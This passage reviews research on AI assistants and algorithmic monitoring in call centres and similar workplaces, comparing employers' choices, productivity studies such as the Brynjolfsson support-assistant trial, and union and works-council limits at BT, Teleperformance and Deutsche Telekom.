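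The Indian comparison is much better, because the agents worked in the same country and occupation and used software that was at least similar. Bell told Partnership on AI in an interview that she had heard from workers who used the same AI technologies in different workplaces, and that managers' choices often determined whether the experience was good or bad. None of the Indian agents belonged to a union, so union membership cannot explain the difference between them, and national law is an unlikely explanation too. This is good evidence that employers have a real choice about how to use such software.

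The study is weaker evidence about why employers choose as they do, because Bell did not measure business models. She doesn't name the employers or give figures for their pay, turnover or length of training, so readers can't tell whether those that required compliance also paid less or lost staff faster. The employers may also have faced different demands from clients. For example, a bank might insist on exact wording, while a retailer might care only whether the customer bought something else. Agents handling calls for these two clients could work under opposite rules at two outsourcers with the same pay and turnover, or even in two teams at one outsourcer.

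Bell could have added a few questions to the diaries, asking each agent how long training lasted, how many of their starting group had since left, what they earned and whether the employer worked for outside clients. With only 20 agents, the answers would have been suggestive at best. Putting the same questions to a few hundred agents would fairly test the business-model claim, provided the survey also recorded what the client's contract required.

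A second comparison is possible within the annotation company, where the testers had no strict targets but their colleagues on client work had deadlines to meet. The company's overall business model can't explain this difference, unless "business model" covers each contract separately. The more direct explanation is that clients were waiting for the colleagues' output, while the company itself wanted the testers' opinions. Bell didn't study the colleagues, so the comparison depends on a brief description of their terms, but it suggests that the pressure on workers can vary with the contract as much as with the company.

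Some findings support the technology as an explanation. Workers at all three sites largely agreed that AI had made their jobs less intellectually demanding. Call-centre agents spent less effort diagnosing problems, annotators drew fewer detailed outlines, and workers in the most automated warehouses had less variety. Since the sites have so little else in common, the tools probably contributed to this change. The warehouse workers' accounts also support this explanation, because many of their comparisons were between more and less automated sites rather than between generous and harsh employers.

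That result is compatible with the Indian contrast. AI may have reduced the skill these jobs required almost everywhere, while each employer still decided whether workers could overrule the software and whether its assessments counted against them. If so, the business model would explain more about decision rights than about deskilling. The study is too small to establish this and has no measurements from before the tools arrived, but this explanation fits what the workers said better than a single cause does.

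### Older tools

The fieldwork ended about eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The call-centre software in the study reacted to keywords and offered replies from templates. Today's language models can write a new answer based on the whole conversation, including what the customer has already tried. The agents' complaints about irrelevant prompts and the annotators' complaints about failed outlines may therefore be weak evidence about current products.

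Better software does not determine who makes the final decision, though. If prompts are rarely wrong, agents have fewer good reasons to ignore them, and an employer loses less by making them compulsory. But the remaining errors may be harder to notice, which makes an agent who is willing and able to object more valuable when one occurs. A company can also still use the software's assessments either to coach agents or to rank them against their colleagues.

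Newer models also make it easier to answer a question Bell left open: why developers built tools for control. The limits of early AI are now a much less plausible explanation. If companies that could buy a flexible assistant keep buying tools that enforce a script, demand from managers is the more likely reason.

Bell also assumed that employers would need people in these jobs for a long time. She noted that American warehousing employed more than 1.8 million people in 2022, over two and a half times as many as a decade earlier, despite 70 years of automation. She argued that full automation could be years, decades or a whole career away, so the quality of the jobs in the meantime deserved attention. That argument doesn't depend on exactly how long it takes. But language models have made it more realistic for a call centre to replace its agents, so employers now have an option besides advising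 or controlling them.

### What Bell recommends

Bell wants employers to ask workers which problems need technology before choosing a product, and to include them again when deciding how to use it. She argues that people who work directly with an AI system should have the final say on decisions it supports, especially where those decisions could affect their evaluations. She asks developers to start from problems that workers identify, look for harmful uses before selling a product, and abandon ideas whose harms they cannot reduce. She also wants unions to bargain over new technology, and governments to give workers a right to know what data their employer collects and why.

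She argues that many of these changes would also benefit employers, since satisfied workers stay longer and know things that managers don't. The batching idea is a plausible example. But she says researchers still need to quantify the business case, and concedes that few companies will voluntarily bear the full cost of reform. She also does not expect wages to make up for the harm, because workers often lack information about a job before they take it and may have few other employers to choose from.

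There is some tension between Bell's diagnosis and her advice. If a company uses AI to control workers because it trains them briefly and replaces them cheaply, giving them the final decision over the software may cost it money. Advice about software could persuade companies that already depend on experienced staff and have simply bought the wrong tool. Other companies would have to change how they hire, pay and compete, which would probably depend more on law or collective bargaining. Bell's recommendations to governments and unions suggest that she agrees.

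The guidelines that followed in 2023 turned parts of the study into a checklist. One item is whether an AI system will reduce workers' autonomy, which could be a sign that the employer is shifting from a high-road approach to a low-road one. In the 2022 study, the business model came first and shaped the use of AI. Under the checklist item, a company could also change its business model as it adopts AI, perhaps because the software has made experienced staff less necessary. Data on pay and turnover collected only after adoption would not show which of these had happened.

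Partnership on AI has since turned to employers. Its *AI is Reshaping our Jobs* describes a two-year programme to bring employees' views into companies' decisions about AI, with plans to interview employers and unions that have signed contracts covering AI. The first two case studies, introduced in *When Companies Listen to Employees About AI, Everyone Benefits*, are about IBM and EXL, a data and AI company with more than 65,000 employees. EXL surveyed 5,500 employees about its internal rules for AI, and the main lesson Partnership on AI draws is that clear rules improve both compliance and innovation.

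That gives workers limited input, closer to the annotators' feedback on their tools than to a right to make decisions. For these case studies, Partnership on AI interviewed company leaders, who can explain why they chose a policy but have an interest in describing it favourably.

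## A support assistant whose advice agents could ignore

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) measured how much an AI assistant changed the work itself, which diaries and interviews cannot do. It followed 5,172 customer-support agents, and about 3 million of their chats, while a software company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Agents could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. Some of the Indian agents in Bell's study had the same freedom, while others had to comply.

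### The company and its turnover

The company is in the Fortune 500 and sells business software to small and medium-sized American firms. It employed some of its support agents directly and hired the rest through four outsourcers. Most agents (89%) worked outside the United States, mostly in the Philippines. They all did much the same job, answering technical questions by text chat. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent much of that time working out what was wrong.

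Agents typically earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets, usually targets for chats per hour and the share of problems solved. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay.

Few agents stayed long, and the company considered anyone with more than six months' experience "very experienced". Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates suggesting that 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year. McKinsey's *Boosting contact-center performance through employee engagement* puts the cost of each new hire at $10,000 to $20,000, including recruitment, training and lost productivity while the new agent learns the job. The cost depends on location, tenure and how much training the job needs, according to McKinsey's *Customer care*.

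Turnover also varies widely. In 2013, Forrester's *Contact Center Agent Turnover Is A Fact Of Life* classed annual turnover below 20% as low and above 50% as high, with some centres at 5% and others above 100%. Contact Center Pipeline's *the retention connection* reports the lowest rates in government, finance and insurance, and the highest in outsourcing, travel and retail. Call centres therefore seem to have different business models, but these figures don't show that the ones with low turnover give agents more discretion.

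In the earlier illustrative model, giving workers discretion paid off once the cost of replacing a worker passed a threshold, which differed depending on whether the employer had cheap AI monitoring. McKinsey's range includes both thresholds, so differences in training costs alone could plausibly lead two call centres to opposite choices.

### An assistant trained on the best agents' chats

A separate AI company built the assistant by further training one of OpenAI's GPT language models on past customer chats. Labels on the chats recorded outcomes, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and which agents the software company considered top performers. This let the model learn habits that are hard to write down as rules. For example, the best agents often ask more questions before diagnosing the problem, which takes longer at first but avoids wasting time on the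 wrong one.

Only the agent could see the suggested replies and links to technical documents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that leaving the final decision to agents made wrong or irrelevant suggestions less likely to reach customers. Because the model made mistakes, the agents' discretion was useful to the employer.

The company rolled out the assistant mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, about two years before the release of ChatGPT. Agents first had to attend a three-hour training session, and only two people ran the sessions. The company also had limited licences, and managers tried not to send a whole team for training at once. As a result, people doing the same job in the same office got the assistant at different times. The average share of a team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to about 70% in January 2021.

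The uneven timing made it possible to estimate the assistant's effect with difference-in-differences, which takes the change in agents' output after they get the assistant and subtracts the change over the same period among agents without it. This removes permanent differences between agents and anything that affects everyone, such as tax season. In the raw figures, agents solved 2.0 problems per hour before they had the assistant and 2.5 afterwards. After adjusting for differences between agents, the time of year and agents' experience, the estimated effect was 0.3 problems per hour, or 15%.

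The method assumes that both groups would have changed at the same rate without the assistant. Managers decided who trained when, so they might have favoured agents who were about to improve. However, the company had first run a small pilot that gave the assistant to 22 agents chosen at random, and their gains were similar in size.

### Who gained

The average chat became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more chats at once. Neither the share of problems they solved nor customer satisfaction changed significantly.

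Less skilled and less experienced agents solved about 30% more problems an hour when they had the assistant. The most skilled agents did not become more productive overall, solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and had slightly less satisfied customers. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not.

The assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems, which appeared often enough in the training data for the model to learn them but not often enough for most agents to know them well. Customers also asked to speak to a manager almost a quarter less often. Both results fit the theory that Bloom and colleagues tested, in which cheaper information lets workers deal with rarer problems without going to someone above them. In that respect, the assistant may have increased agents' autonomy. (The data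 cover customers' requests for a manager, though, not how often a manager took over.)

Customers also became more polite. The sentiment of their messages rose by 0.18 on a scale from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). Bell's Indian agents had wanted help with angry customers, and this assistant seems to have provided some.

Among agents with less than six months' experience, those with the assistant were also about 10 percentage points less likely to leave, from a baseline of 25%. This result is less certain than the others, because the company may have given licences to people it expected to stay.

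These results give the employer reasons both to allow agents discretion and to control them. If agents stay longer because they like having an assistant they can ignore, discretion becomes more attractive. But getting beginners up to speed in two months also makes experienced agents cheaper to replace, so the employer has less reason to offer discretion to keep them.

### What happened when the assistant failed

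Brynjolfsson and colleagues used outages to test whether agents were faster only because they were copying the assistant's suggestions. In these outages, technical faults stopped the suggestions for anything from a few minutes to a few hours. If agents had learned nothing, they should have gone back to their old speed.

When the assistant was down one month after agents got it, they were not much faster than they had been before using it. After three months, they were faster even without its suggestions. The agents who improved had followed many suggestions from the start, while those who had mostly ignored them were no faster during outages.

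This is some of the best evidence that workers can learn from an AI assistant, but the test measured how long chats lasted, not whether agents solved the problem. Chats were 15 to 25% shorter during outages than before agents had the assistant, but only 10 to 15% shorter when it was working. Losing the assistant is unlikely to make people faster, so the outages may have coincided with easier chats. The agents who followed the most suggestions may also have been keener to learn in the first place.

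Other experiments have found that AI help harms learning. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people on mathematics and reading comprehension. AI improved their performance at first, but they did sharply worse when it was taken away after 10 to 15 minutes. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. People who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more.

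These results may not conflict. A support agent who sends a suggested question still has to read the customer's answer and decide what to do next, so following the suggestion can be practice in a way that copying the answer to a puzzle usually isn't. The agents also had months to learn, while the mathematics and reading sessions lasted minutes.

### Why agents followed more of the advice

On average, agents followed 38% of suggestions. Those who followed the most in their first month with the assistant had productivity gains of close to 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed the fewest. Agents followed more suggestions over the next few months. Those with more than a year's experience started out following 30%, compared with 37% for newcomers, but had caught up after five months. The share of suggestions the most skilled agents followed rose as quickly as everyone else's, even though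 the quality of their chats had slipped slightly.

Learning explains part of this. Agents could find out which suggestions worked by trying them, and it makes sense that sceptics tried more as they saw results. That's a good explanation for beginners, but a poor one for experts whose results got slightly worse.

Part of the increase may also come from how the AI company measured adherence. It counted a suggestion as followed if the agent typed something very similar, so agents who had picked up the assistant's style would appear to follow more suggestions even when they wrote their own replies. There is some evidence that styles converged. The similarity between low-skilled and high-skilled agents' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means identical in meaning, and low-skilled agents changed their writing the most.

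Bonuses could explain the experts' behaviour. With the assistant, the most skilled agents handled slightly more chats an hour but solved a slightly smaller share of them, so they solved about as many problems per hour as before. Bonuses usually depended on speed and the share of problems solved, not on customer satisfaction. An expert who could have written a better reply therefore had little financial reason to do so when the assistant had already suggested an adequate one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experts may have taken the easier option, but they had no data on individual pay and could not test whether bonuses contributed. An employer could test this by removing the speed bonus for a random group of experienced agents and checking whether they followed fewer suggestions.

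If bonuses were the cause, the agents had less autonomy than their right to ignore the assistant suggests. Nobody penalised them for rejecting a suggestion, whereas some Indian employers in effect penalised workers for doing so. But writing their own replies took time, which affected their pay.

Paying for quality instead of speed may not solve this for long. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) discusses a result by Bastani and Cachon (2025) about workers who check an AI's output. When the AI is nearly always right, a worker can accept everything and still score well. The payment needed to keep people checking is therefore inversely proportional to the AI's error rate, so it grows about tenfold if errors fall from 10% to 1%. The paper's solution is to plant some cases that the AI gets wrong and pay people for catching them. This method was designed for jobs such as data annotation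 and would be riskier in a live chat, where a planted mistake could reach a customer.

### Paying agents for training data

The assistant learned much of its advice from the chats of the company's best agents, who benefited little from using it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not report that the company paid these agents for the use of their chats, and they ask whether companies should pay workers for the data they provide.

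The best agents could even end up worse off. Managers thought the assistant might have increased bonuses, but said that companies commonly raise targets when too many people meet them. If that happened, the best agents would face harder targets because beginners had learned from their work. Their experience would also be worth less to the employer.

The company also has its own reason to care about this, because if experts mostly send what the assistant suggests, its future training data will contain fewer original solutions and more of the model's own phrasing. No harm was visible by June 2021, when the data ended. Agents who started with a later version of the model gained about as much in their first month as those who started earlier. But that was within a year of the main rollout, and the company's products were fairly stable. The risk is greater when a product or a tax rule changes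 and agents have to work out answers that aren't in past chats.

Paying agents for their old chats would be fairer but would not encourage them to find new answers. *Brave New Data* (2026), a theoretical paper on how companies should pay experts for data, treats existing knowledge and further investigation as separate contributions that one contract has to reward. A call centre could do this simply by giving skilled agents paid time to correct the assistant. One manager told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that some contact centres already ask skilled agents to review the assistant's suggestions and write better ones.

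It is also unclear how long payment should last. The creative workers interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) all wanted compensation if their work trained AI models. Many said their salary would be enough while they were employed, but they would want more if the company kept using their work after they left. In a call centre that loses 60% of its agents every year, many of the people whose chats trained the model will soon have left.

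### Freedom over the wording but not the remedy

The study has no group of agents who had to follow the suggestions, so it cannot show whether the freedom to ignore them affected the results. It also has no data on wages and does not report whether agents had a part in choosing the assistant. The records show whether each agent worked for the software company or an outsourcer. Comparing the two groups could have been a useful test of the business-model claim, but the main estimates pool them. The comparison would also be difficult because the outsourcers did not consistently record the quality of agents' work.

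*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who use an algorithm, recommends designing trials that separate the effect of human discretion from the effect of the tool. A call centre could do this by giving two randomly assigned groups of agents the same assistant and requiring only one group to follow its advice. The later customer-service experiments described here did not do this, but they do show more about the value of agents' freedom.

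In early 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran a four-week trial of an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the trial, which involved 5,940 agents with less than a year's experience. Alibaba gave the assistant to a random half of them. These agents could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it, and they used the assistant in about a fifth of chats. Use grew during the trial, but only because agents sent more suggestions unedited.

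With the assistant, agents identified problems 7.9% faster and got slightly better ratings from customers. But customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's standard procedures determined which solutions agents could offer, and that the assistant did not change those procedures. Agents could reject all of its suggestions, but they had no additional authority to offer a different remedy. That authority may matter more than control over the wording to an agent who wants to solve the customer's problem.

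The trial also confirmed that an optional assistant can make good agents worse. The agents with the best ratings before the trial used it least, but their ratings fell by 0.28 points out of 5, and slightly more of their customers came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted these agents' work. When the agents used it, they spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly later in the conversation. Being able to reject each suggestion didn't prevent this, perhaps because the agents didn't notice it happening.

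The worst-rated agents gained 0.81 points, though the assistant may not have caused all of that gain. When people are ranked on a few weeks of ratings, some land at the bottom through bad luck, and their ratings tend to recover without help. The estimated effect is about as large as the whole increase in these agents' ratings, so it would include any such recovery.

Four weeks is also too short to tell whether agents learn or lose skills. *Harvard* describes a year-long experiment with 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations. Agents with AI suggestions replied 22% faster and sent more messages, but these figures do not show how well they would have done without the suggestions.

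How AI affects agents' experience seems to depend on the rest of their job. Zhang and Narayandas (2025) found in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* that AI at a meal-delivery company improved the mood of agents who only handled chats but worsened the mood of those who also worked in other channels. *Customer Service Representative’s Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025) reports interviews with 13 agents at a power-grid company. AI saved them typing and memorising, but gave them new things to learn and comply with, and added psychological strain.

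### From writing replies to supervising them

By August 2024, Alibaba was testing an AI system that talked to customers itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 647 gig workers. Of these, 302 were randomly assigned to supervise the AI on some standard problems while handling their other chats as usual. They could take over a chat from the AI whenever they wanted, and monitoring software also handed them chats when the AI couldn't handle the problem or the customer was getting frustrated.

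| What happened in the AI's chats | Share of chats | Customer rating (out of 5) | Customers returning with the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a technical problem | 44.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | Down 0.93 | Up 6 percentage points |
| Worker chose to take over | 12.3% | Down 0.52 | Down 3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) |
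| AI finished alone | 35.0% | Down 0.86 | No clear change |

The changes in the table are relative to similar chats that other workers handled without the AI. Workers who took over on their own initiative did better than those who got a chat after the customer was already frustrated. The trial did not randomise who triggered the takeover, so this difference may not be due to workers' discretion. Workers who chose to step in usually did so earlier, before the customer became very unhappy, and Wang and colleagues think the timing mattered more than whose decision it was. Takeovers that the software triggered for technical problems also came early, and those chats got normal ratings.

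Still, the workers noticed some problems before the software detected them, and the company benefited when they stepped in. Alibaba paid them by the number of chats, and a chat that the AI could handle earned them the same amount whether they or the AI finished it. Stepping in therefore meant extra work for no extra money, but workers chose to do it in about one chat in eight.

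## Monitoring and union agreements in telecom call centres

Telecom call centres may score an agent on a dozen measures or more, but many agents have a union or works council that can negotiate over how managers use the scores. Call centres are therefore a good place to see how much difference worker power makes.

For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 people in 2022 and early 2023 about monitoring at two large employers. Twenty-two worked in Britain for the telecom company BT or Teleperformance, an outsourcer. The other 12 worked for Teleperformance in Greece, and all but one were migrants.

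### What BT and Teleperformance measured

BT recorded how long agents talked to each customer, how long they spent on follow-up work and how soon they were ready for the next call. It also measured adherence, or how closely an agent kept to the day's schedule. One agent said leaving at 10:01 instead of 10:00 lowered his adherence, even when a customer had kept him on the line. Another said agents might start with 10 or 11 targets and end up with as many as 16.

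In Greece, Teleperformance monitored bathroom and cigarette breaks, the number and length of calls, customer reviews, tone of voice and accuracy. Managers also ranked workers in league tables.

The scores affected pay and could lead to people losing their jobs. A worker in Greece said bonuses depended on the statistics and two evaluations a week. An interviewee at BT described an older adviser whose cases took longer because he tended to listen to the customer first and do the work afterwards, and the company eventually managed him out. A time target can in this way remove a worker's choice of method even when there is no rule about the method.

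BT also made experienced agents follow scripts. One agent knew nearly all the procedures for all the products but still had to go through them as written. This made his calls longer, although managers wanted them shorter. If his account is typical, BT was paying for experience it prevented agents from using. The company may have had good reasons, such as legal wording or mistakes by newer staff, but Dencik and colleagues interviewed agents and supervisors, not the executives who set the policy.

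Most interviewees thought the monitoring was excessive, but few blamed the software itself. Some thought a call centre could not work without constant measurement. They also saw supervisors use the same data differently. A lenient one might overlook a late return from a break, while a micromanager would pursue it. One BT interviewee with supervisory experience said that when directors complained about a result, it became the call floor's priority for that month. Dencik and colleagues conclude that workers "see through" the technology to the business model, the company culture and their managers.

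The workers were well placed to judge their supervisors because they had worked under several while using the same software. But they could not see how directors chose that software or what the directors' alternatives were. "Business model" also has a broad meaning in these interviews, closer to the pursuit of profit and productivity than to a choice between skilled and low-paid staff.

BT's case counts against the narrower version of the claim. BT employed its agents directly, many of them belonged to the Communication Workers Union, and a large share of the British interviewees had been with their employer for more than 15 years. Such an employer should have more use for its agents' judgement than an outsourcer with short contracts, but agents at both described close monitoring. Dencik and colleagues were looking for similarities between the sites, not comparing them, and they found many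 of the BT interviewees through the union, so the interviews can't show which employer was stricter. They do show that direct employment and a union were not enough to prevent tight control.

One possible explanation is that BT's agents stayed despite the monitoring. In the model of discretion and control, low turnover favours discretion only if control would make more people leave. Long-serving agents whose pay or pensions would be hard to match elsewhere may put up with a lot of monitoring, so the employer loses little by monitoring them. BT may also not have minded losing some of them, since it announced in May 2023 that it would cut up to 55,000 jobs by 2030. Nobody has tested either idea.

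Agents found ways to recover a little freedom. Some at BT turned their computer cameras away. In Greece, workers put heavy objects on their keyboards or moved the mouse every few minutes to look busy. An employer that relies on such monitoring data may therefore be measuring how well workers have learned to meet the software's criteria.

### Customer segments, outsourcing and coaching

Long before employers bought AI, researchers used business strategy to explain differences between call-centre jobs. Around 2000, the American scholar Rosemary Batt found that companies tended to serve large business customers with agents who had more skill and discretion, and households with agents in narrower, more scripted jobs. In a 2002 study of a national sample of American call centres, she found fewer resignations and faster sales growth where employers combined skilled jobs, participation in decisions,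 relatively good pay and job security. Lower quit rates explained part of the link between these practices and sales growth, and the results differed by customer segment.

This is close to what the model predicts, although successful call centres may simply be able to afford better jobs. Batt's work also helps explain why one telecom company can seem to have two business models. An agent who keeps a large corporate account has more chances to make money by using judgement than an agent at the same company who explains household bills.

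The Global Call Center Project, which Batt ran with David Holman, Ursula Holtgrewe and others, surveyed almost 2,500 centres in 17 countries in the mid-2000s. Outsourcers generally paid less, monitored more and gave agents less discretion than in-house centres did. BT may be an exception, or in-house centres may have become more like outsourcers since then.

Unions contested the same changes throughout this period. *Resistance in the Digital Workplace*, a history dissertation, describes how a mostly female, unionised workforce at AT&T and Bell Atlantic fought over automation, living standards and job security between 1965 and 2005. Their union was the Communications Workers of America (CWA), which is separate from the British union with a similar name.

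In *Making Call Center Jobs Better*, Doellgast and O'Brady (2020) analysed replies from 2,100 call-centre workers to a December 2017 survey of CWA members about the effects of monitoring. More than half felt emotionally drained by their work every day, and more than half had at some time been prescribed medication for a stress- or anxiety-related condition. A quarter had to follow company scripts word for word, and another 39% could change them only slightly. About 70% thought their employer used monitoring data mainly for discipline, while about 30% agreed that it helped them develop their skills.

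How managers used the data mattered, as well as how much they collected. Stress was higher among workers who reported frequent discipline and unreasonable targets, and lower among those with more training and more freedom in how they spoke to customers. Of the workers with high stress, 70% had to follow scripts closely, compared with 47% of those with low stress.

The differences between employers are more useful for the business-model claim. At the two companies with the least stress, about a third of workers reported very high stress, compared with over 60% at most of the others. The best company had good training, less punitive monitoring and less fear of outsourcing. The worst had poor training, low discretion, strict discipline and widespread fear of offshoring. All these workers had the same union and lived in the same country, so union membership and national law probably do not explain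 the gap.

That looks a lot like a high road and a low road within one unionised industry. However, stress also varied between groups of workers at the same company with different union contracts, which a company-wide business model can't explain. Only about 5% of the relevant workforce replied, and highly stressed workers may have been more likely both to reply and to judge their managers harshly.

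### Two ways to limit monitoring

American and British unions mostly have to win limits on software by bargaining, whereas German and Norwegian law gives worker representatives a stronger bargaining position. *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2023) compared call centres at two similar telecom companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. At both, worker representatives protected workers' privacy and some of their discretion when the company introduced remote monitoring and workforce-management software.

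The Norwegian union got its strongest help from a regulator, after the software was already in place. Greco (2023) explains in *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers* that management brought in AI software that increased surveillance, as well as video monitoring that recorded workers' screens. The union objected, and when the two sides could not agree, it complained to the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, which ruled that the monitoring system was illegal. The ruling did not settle what the company could do instead, but it led management to resume negotiations.

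*Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025), describes the later negotiations as more cooperative. Management consulted the unions about a training platform that used real-time analysis to find gaps in agents' skills. A joint task force also considered AI speech-analysis software and restricted its use for identifying individuals' performance, though the company could still study calls.

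In Germany, the works council could act before the company bought any software because it had a right of consent, and an employer who refuses to negotiate may have to do without the software. The telecom company agreed to consult the works council before each purchase and to set out its digital technology plans for the next two years. It also agreed to use AI to improve the working environment while protecting privacy.

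Doellgast told Greco that Germany's system, based on prevention, and Norway's, based on complaint, each have advantages. Norway's data protection law covers every worker, whereas many German workers have no collective agreement, or have a works council too weak to make much use of its rights.

The two companies were similar, so the comparison is good evidence that unions can reach comparable limits by different legal routes. It is weaker evidence that law caused the limits, since both countries have strong protections. A comparison with a similar company whose workers have fewer rights would test this better.

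### How Deutsche Telekom's agreements work

Deutsche Telekom has some of the most detailed agreements on AI in call centres, but it is an unusual company. It used to belong to the state, and the German government still held nearly 32% of its shares in 2022. *Human-centered AI through employee participation* (Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly 80% of the company's workforce is unionised.

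The first agreements were about jobs. In 2010 the company promised that automation would reduce subcontracting first, and that it would retrain its own employees for other work if automation affected them. In the mid-2010s the works council spent eight months studying how new digital tools were affecting skills, jobs and performance. Management then agreed to produce a "digi-road map" of planned technology and to discuss its likely effects on staff numbers, service quality and job content.

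Under a separate agreement on IT systems, managers consult the works council before buying a new product. A joint committee then assesses the risk to employees and decides whether the product needs formal negotiation. One important test is whether the product can record or track individuals, because the company may report performance only for groups of five or more.

Suppose that four agents in a group of five take six minutes over an average call and the fifth takes 11. The manager sees a group average of seven minutes. That is enough to notice a problem and offer the group some training, but not enough to discipline the slow agent, who may simply be getting the hardest calls. (A manager who could compare two overlapping groups might still work out one person's figure by subtraction, so the protection depends on how the software forms the groups.)

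Agents can see their own results and choose whether to share them with a team leader, who is not allowed to ask for them. The data keeps much of its value for coaching. This arrangement reverses the one at BT and Teleperformance, where managers had the figures and agents had to explain them.

Another agreement covers workforce analytics, meaning software that looks for patterns in data about staff. It bans using this software to monitor an individual's performance or behaviour, and bans automated decisions without human oversight. An expert group with equal numbers from management and the works council reviews the tools.

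In October 2022 management and the works council added an AI Manifesto. The company must tell employees when they are interacting with a learning machine, and only people may make decisions that significantly affect someone's employment. Employees can ask for a review of a machine's conclusion that affects them indirectly. The company may not use AI to analyse or influence employees' emotions or mental state.

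To apply the Manifesto, the works council sorts AI systems into five levels of risk. Level 1 systems pose little or no threat to employees and need no special rules. Level 5 systems could monitor people's behaviour or performance in ways that affect their pay, and management cannot introduce them without the works council's consent. The council may accept one later if an evaluation shows that the company has ruled out the harmful use.

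According to Haipeter and colleagues, a system that reduces employees' freedom to make decisions may be only level 2. Management then has to be open about the system and assess its risks. The works council has its strongest powers over surveillance, because German law gives it a right of consent there. Management could therefore find it easier to introduce an AI system that prescribes which solution every agent offers, without recording who complied, than one that leaves agents free to decide but scores them. The agreements protect workers from some of the consequences of not following software instructions, but they contain much less about who decides what the customer gets.

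Management also benefits from the procedure. The works council used to negotiate a separate agreement for each new tool, which took too long once AI began to change quickly. Now a standard set of rules applies to every tool, and the two sides negotiate only where a system departs from it. Works councillors told Haipeter and colleagues that they had rarely needed their veto. This could mean that managers no longer propose the worst products, or that the council lets most of them through. The study, conducted about a year after the Manifesto, relied on company agreements and works councillors' accounts and has no data on agents' daily work.

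BT and Deutsche Telekom are both former state monopolies with unionised, long-serving agents, but British law has nothing like a German works council's right of consent. If BT's individual scoring and Deutsche Telekom's group scoring are both typical, the difference is more likely due to law than to pay or turnover. Confirming this would require running the same survey at both companies, with questions about customers, wages and outsourcing as well as monitoring.

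Experienced worker representatives in large companies are also better able to use their rights. Works councils in smaller German firms often lack the time and technical knowledge to do so, and react to new technology after management has chosen it.

### The EU ban on reading workers' emotions

Deutsche Telekom's ban on analysing emotions is now close to a general rule in the European Union. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Doellgast and colleagues note that the prohibition affects software that employers increasingly use for coaching and hiring.

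The law applies to voice analysis because it defines emotion recognition by the use of biometric data, which includes the sound of a voice. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give the example of a call centre that illegally uses webcams and voice recognition to track whether its employees are angry. A product like the one in Bell's study, which assessed the emotional tone of Indian agents, would be very difficult to use lawfully in Europe if it analysed agents' voices.

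But the ban still allows software to measure how loudly or quickly an agent talks, as long as it does not use this to infer an emotion. The software may prompt an agent to slow down, but it may not report that the agent sounds irritated. The ban also does not cover analysis of only the words of a conversation, because text does not count as biometric data under it. An employer could transcribe a call and have a language model check the transcript for empathetic phrases, which might put agents under much the same pressure to perform sympathy. Data protection law and works councils' rights would still apply to such checks.

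The Commission's guidelines also allow call centres to track customers' emotions, for example to help staff deal with angry ones, as several of Bell's agents wanted. Managers could, however, use a customer's anger to judge the agent. The guidelines also allow emotion recognition for an employee's personal training, provided the results do not reach human resources or affect the employee's assessment or promotion. Someone has to check that these results are kept separate, and a call centre with a works council is more likely to have someone who can.

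### What North American contracts limit

The United States has no equivalent ban or right of consent, so agents there depend more on union contracts. *AI in contact centers* (Doellgast, O'Brady and colleagues, 2023) describes how call centres have increasingly used AI since the mid-2010s to handle customers' requests, do back-office work, and monitor, coach and schedule agents. Earlier software had already made it easier to move call-centre jobs abroad.

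In 2023, CWA and researchers from Cornell and McMaster universities surveyed nearly 3,000 of the union's call-centre members. CWA's secretary-treasurer, Ameenah Salaam, described the results to the US Senate in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*. Most respondents said automated feedback on their calls increased their stress. Tools for training and for finding information about products and customers improved job satisfaction.

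These workers thus distinguished augmentation from algorithmic management much as researchers do. CWA has a stake in the survey's results, but they are more credible because its members found some tools helpful. Salaam also reported that compulsory prompts sometimes recommended solutions that broke company policy, so agents risked discipline for following the prompts.

CWA's contracts protect agents from this kind of software in several ways. Some require managers to notify agents before monitoring them, or to monitor them less often. Others allow the results to be used only for coaching, guarantee time between calls or limit webcams in agents' homes. Doellgast and colleagues found that CWA agreements at major telecom and airline companies restrict discipline for missing time-based targets, such as schedule adherence and average call length. CWA's *Customer Service Resources for Members*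 gives local branches model wording on many of these subjects.

Few of these clauses were originally written to govern AI. A rule that managers may not punish agents for long calls works equally well whether supervisors time calls with a stopwatch or a machine-learning system. It also keeps helping agents as chatbots take over the simple questions and leave them with longer calls and angrier customers.

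Yet most of CWA's own members said in the 2017 survey that employers used monitoring mainly for discipline. Contracts differ, and some of those workers may not have had the strongest clauses. An agent may also feel punished by constant criticism that never becomes a formal warning. (Across sectors, Equitable Growth (2026) found that union members reported more automated monitoring than other workers, though it is unclear why.)

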